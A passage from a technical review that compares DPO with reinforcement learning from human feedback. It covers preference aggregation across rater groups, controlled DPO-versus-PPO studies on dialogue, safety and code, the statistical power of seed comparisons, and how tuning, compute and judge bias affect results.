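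*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each response's reward by the response's probability, which makes the policy's probabilities proportional to reward. This suits tasks where a reward of zero has a fixed meaning. Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so adding 1 to every reward in the running example leaves the preferences unchanged but would turn the policy's proportions from 1:2:0 into 2:3:1.

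### Finding the response that is best on average

The other answer is to choose the response with the highest average reward across people. Shirali and colleagues argue for this aim because comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant. A rule such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group would depend on these arbitrary constants, while the ranking by average reward does not. Under this aim, sharpening the policy with a small β is harmless because it concentrates the policy on the response with the highest average reward.

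Averaging preference strengths requires a common unit, but the Bradley–Terry model measures the strength of a preference by how consistently someone chooses. A difference of eight units may therefore mean that the grant information matters enormously to a student, or only that the student chooses consistently.

Given the impossibility result, any loss with this aim needs information about the raters. Shirali and colleagues first consider data in which some labels come in pairs from the same person. They use these pairs to estimate how much people differ, and a corrected DPO loss adds this variance estimate to the predicted win rate. In a synthetic test with three groups, DPO favoured a compromise that did poorly on average, and the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average reward.

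For the first population in the grant example, the correction at its theoretical strength would make the error worse. It would raise the grant answer's lead from 0.34 to 0.55, on the assumption that the 58.5% win rate understates that lead. Tripling the strength would raise the lead to 1.1. Shirali and colleagues also found that stronger corrections worked better, but no one can tell from anonymous data which strength is right.

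With a label from every group on every pair, an exact solution exists. Their loss keeps only the pairs on which all groups agree and multiplies the implicit reward difference by the number of groups. It works because the odds of a unanimous vote for one response over the other are

product of σ(dᵤ) / product of σ(−dᵤ) = e^(sum of dᵤ),

where dᵤ is the reward difference for group u. The sum is the average difference times the number of groups, which is exactly what the loss needs.

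In the first population, a panel of four users from the majority and one from the minority has a sum of 4 · 1 − 8 = −4, so 98% of unanimous panels choose the grant answer. But only 0.5% of panels are unanimous, and the labels from the other panels are wasted. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three groups if the loss depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

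Shirali and colleagues tested the loss by training Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF responses with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. DPO's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the new loss raised this to 71.7%. The simulation resampled each pair's labels until all three groups agreed, which avoided the loss's main drawback. Explicit reward models scored 89.6% with ordinary training and 93.9% with the new loss, so using an explicit reward model improved agreement much more than accounting for the groups did. As a more practical method for real data, they suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the models' scores, and using the result to relabel the pairs for ordinary DPO.

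A model can learn where raters disagree even if nobody recorded who they were. Siththaranjan and colleagues train explicit reward models that output a distribution of scores instead of a single number. On HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Ranking responses by a very low quantile of the predicted distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking this way favours responses that score acceptably by every standard, even if they are not the best on average.

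Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how close to the best average a method can be sure to get. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and let κ measure how sharply users choose, so that a user prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(κ · (u(y₁) − u(y₂))). With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a ratio between the best possible average utility and its own below

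(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is about 2.5 at κ = 5.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that at least ties, on average, with every other policy within the same KL divergence of the reference model. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with κ under a KL limit. The proof uses comparisons drawn from a distribution very different from the reference model's, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the ratio can still grow exponentially when the two distributions match.

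## Whether DPO falls short of reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons

If incomplete coverage, displacement or limited capacity matter in practice, reinforcement learning should produce better models than DPO from the same preference data. Most studies that compare the two find an advantage for reinforcement learning, usually small on general benchmarks and sometimes large on code. But these studies rarely trained the two methods on the same responses or toward the same target.

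### Dialogue, safety and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made an early case against DPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They argue that every policy PPO can produce from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has other minimisers PPO cannot produce. Their example, like that of Song and colleagues, includes a third response with a probability of exactly zero under the reference model. If the only label marks the first response as better than the second, a policy that gives 10% probability to the first and 90% to the third minimises the DPO loss. PPO cannot produce this policy because its KL penalty is infinite.

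They also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO made some responses outside the data more likely, in one case raising the probability from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

For a larger test, they trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The table gives the share of safe answers and the helpfulness score from an evaluation model.

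| Starting model and pairs | DPO, safe | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe | PPO, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning, all pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Further fine-tuning on safe responses, all pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

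In the last two rows, DPO started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses, while PPO apparently started from the general one. PPO does much better in the first three rows, but DPO does better on both measures in the fourth. The study's summary table compares the DPO result from the fourth row with the PPO result from the first, so the two methods in that comparison were trained on different pairs.

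Fine-tuning on safe responses beforehand helped DPO much more than PPO. This fits the coverage account, because the fine-tuning moved the reference model closer to the preference data. After four rounds of iterative DPO on newly generated responses, 99.9% of answers were safe, but helpfulness was still low at −2.96.

On HH-RLHF, DPO scored an average of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 under a reward model that was not used in training. Training on fresh samples therefore closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, a difference that would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. Human raters preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

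The largest gap was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After one epoch of DPO, it solved none and wrote many meaningless snippets. But PPO trained the model on its own programs, scored by running them against tests, while DPO trained it on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset.

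The two methods trained on more similar data on APPS, another set of programming problems. There, iterative DPO used the model's own samples and took a correct program from the dataset only if the model had found none. On the introductory problems, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% after supervised fine-tuning, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. At 7 billion parameters, PPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, scoring 29.4% compared with 30.0%.

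### The same labels for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods using the same labelled pairs, starting from Tulu 2 13B and averaging the results over six categories of benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
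| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO is significant at the 5% level in a paired test. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, where the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 under DPO and to 79.4 under PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly ahead in safety on average.

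The dataset affected scores much more than the training method did. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback by only 0.6 points, though accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%.

PPO can also use prompts that have no labelled responses. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. This is an advantage in data, since offline DPO needs a labelled pair for every prompt it learns from.

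### Rankings at different model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares eight methods within one software framework, using Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes. The models trained on GSM8K problems, with preference pairs made from their own solutions. SGRPO, the main online method, is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

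| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |
| SGRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 | no run | no run |

SGRPO was 1.5 points behind DPO at the smallest model size and 8.9 points ahead at the next. The study had no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether this lead holds for larger models. The lead did not carry over to MATH, a harder benchmark, where the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 26.58% with SGRPO and 26.50% with DPO.

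SimPO ranked last among these trained models at the three smaller sizes but first at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to scale, because training with LoRA instead of all parameters made little difference at 3 billion. Part of the reversal comes from answer format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.69% with strict matching but 62.9% with more flexible answer extraction. With flexible extraction at 7 billion parameters, DPO ranks first with 84.99% and SimPO ranks fourth of five offline methods with 80.97%.

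The 7-billion-parameter results also come from effectively one run per method, because a software bug gave every seed the same data order and made repeated runs identical. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the offline runs at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion. At 1.5 billion, SimPO's accuracy fell from 43.44% to an average of 38.67%, and DPO's from 51.18% to 49.08%. A new data order could therefore erase SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion.

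### What five seeds can detect

Li also compared plain DPO with 19 other preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. With so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19, which gives 0.0026.

| Loss | Mean accuracy, % | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
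| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, had the largest gain, but the gain did not meet the corrected significance threshold. Only SimPO's difference from DPO met it, and SimPO did worse than DPO. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

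The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, but that is inconsistent with DPO's standard deviation of 2.27. If both methods vary that much, the standard error of the difference between two five-seed averages is 2.27 · √(2/5), or 1.44 points. To pass the corrected threshold, the observed difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6 points. An 80% chance of passing requires a true difference of nearly 8 points. Detecting a one-point difference with the same probability would take about 150 seeds per method.

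ORPO's gain is therefore uncertain but may be real. Its 95% confidence interval, without correction for the 19 comparisons, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Four of the five highest-scoring losses, the four in the upper part of the table, limit how far preferred responses lose probability. This pattern could be a coincidence, since it was noticed only after the results were known. A new experiment could test it with a single comparison, which would not need that correction.

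Showing that two methods perform equally well requires a different test. Yuan chose a margin of 5 points before the main runs and counted an ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for its change lay within that margin. Over eight seeds, extracting fields from filings passed with a change of −0.55 points, but writing tool calls did not pass, with a change of −3.52. In Li's experiment, even the hinge loss, which averaged only 0.11 points above DPO, would need a margin of about 3 points to pass.

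Running more seeds would not show whether a difference holds for another model, dataset or benchmark. It is also unclear what changed between seeds in Li's experiments, because Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses reached identical final values across all five seeds, yet accuracy varied for every loss.

### Tuning, β and compute

A comparison can favour whichever method its researchers tuned more carefully. In Xu and colleagues' tests on introductory APPS problems, their first version of PPO scored 18.0%, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected, raised PPO's score to 38.1%. Larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy raised it to 44.4%. For DPO, they kept the learning rate fixed, tuned the batch size, and found that varying β between 0.05 and 0.2 had little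 effect. They trained PPO on code for up to 16 epochs and chose the best checkpoint using validation data, but trained DPO for one epoch because its performance got worse with more training.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods with the same tuning budget, trying up to three values for each of three settings per method. The comparison took more than 3,500 runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. DPO ran online, so it also had fresh samples. The next table shows win rates against the supervised model, as judged by a larger reward model.

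| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

With 200 prompts per comparison, the differences between the first three methods are within sampling error. These results suggest that DPO can match simple policy-gradient methods when it trains on fresh samples. PPO's low score is less informative because the hyperparameter search covered learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature, but not batch size or advantage normalisation, which Xu and colleagues found important.

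Tuning each method separately can also give them different targets. Ivison and colleagues chose β = 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO, so for the same reward difference, DPO's target moves the log-odds five times as far from the reference model. Li used β = 0.1 for DPO and no KL penalty for SGRPO. Comparing the best version of each method helps a developer choose between them but does not test whether DPO reaches the RLHF optimum.

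One comparison by Xu and colleagues comes closer to such a test. On HH-RLHF, PPO with a fixed reference model and β = 0.1 scored 0.716, and DPO with the same β scored 0.611. The two runs still differed in their responses and length of training.

Using the same settings for every loss may also be unfair. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so β = 0.1 has a different meaning in SimPO. To reach the target margin of 0.5 that Li used, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by 5 nats. That gap is extreme and may explain SimPO's poor results at small sizes.

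Reinforcement learning also uses more compute. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback took nine hours, while PPO took three days plus ten hours for the reward model. In Li's runs at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO took 0.33 GPU-hours and SGRPO took 2.8. With the same compute, a developer could run DPO about eight times with different settings, or run it once and use the rest to generate and label new responses.

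### Length and the choice of judge

Reward models can favour long answers, and reinforcement learning can then train a model to write longer ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, reduced the reward for overlong responses for this reason. DPO can also learn to favour length from its training pairs. In most of Yuan's data, preferred responses had about 200 words and rejected ones about 90, so without length normalisation a model could have separated those pairs by length alone. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 judged only which response was more helpful, with no correction for length.

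The judge can also have the same biases as the training signal. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, although the two methods' overall instruction-following scores were nearly equal. Their best reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a similar model as its judge. During three epochs of PPO, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, while IFEval peaked after half an epoch and GSM8K after one. The benchmark used to select a checkpoint can therefore affect which method wins.

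Judges also make mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with human raters on about 60% of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, and Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at 70%. If that judge erred at random on 30% of pairs, even a model that always wrote the better answer would have a win rate of only 70%. GRPO's 75% win rate on summaries is higher, so either the judge was more accurate on those pairs or its errors favoured the trained model.

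Tests with checkable answers don't need a judge, but their scores can still be misleading. At one checkpoint in Yuan's runs, field-extraction accuracy was 61.6% with exact matching and 98.8% when the scorer treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

### How developers use both methods

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe using DPO at different points in training. According to Lambert, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained with DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning. LFM2's developers used a length-normalised version on partly fresh data, before a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Apertus 1.5* describes these two stages in the opposite order. Nemotron 3's training included one offline stage that combined DPO with a loss that classifies single responses as good or bad.

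Olmo 3's preference data pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one, for example Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. This recipe is based on the idea that the difference in quality matters more than which models wrote the answers. Lambert thinks DPO works especially well in such recipes, where a model has learned from many teachers, and may contribute less in cleaner ones. This suggests that off-policy pairs can still be useful, even though in theory samples from the policy itself are better.

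Cost is another reason to choose DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents for research tasks, where online reinforcement learning is expensive. It generated several attempts at each task with the supervised model, paired the two best with the two worst, and ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs.

*Rufus-Air* uses online reinforcement learning for open-ended answers, whose quality no program can check. It takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF and scores the policy's own responses with an existing reward model. These choices show what developers find practical, but the recipes differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning.

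### What a comparison has to hold fixed

A comparison can separate a failure of optimisation from a difference in data only if all runs use the same starting model, prompts, β, fixed reference model and source of feedback. One way to match the feedback is to treat a reward model as the true reward, use it directly for reinforcement learning, and label DPO's pairs with the win probabilities it implies. Both methods then have the same known target, and these soft labels avoid the infinite margins that single labels cause.

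Four runs would then isolate the main differences:

| Runs compared | Main difference |
|---|---|
| DPO on other models' responses and DPO on the starting model's responses | Who wrote the responses |
| DPO on the starting model's responses and online DPO | Whether the samples follow the changing policy |
| Online DPO and reinforcement learning | The loss and the optimiser |

DPO and reinforcement learning should also get the same number of generated responses and the same tuning budget. Researchers could then estimate each policy's RLHF objective from its own samples, without a separate judge.

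The DPO loss would also help to identify the cause. With soft labels, its excess over the labels' average entropy measures how badly the policy fits the training pairs. If the excess is close to zero but the RLHF objective is low, the pairs do not contain enough information about the responses the policy writes. If a longer run or another learning rate removes a large excess, training had stopped too early. If the excess persists across optimisers but disappears in a larger network, limited capacity is the more likely cause.
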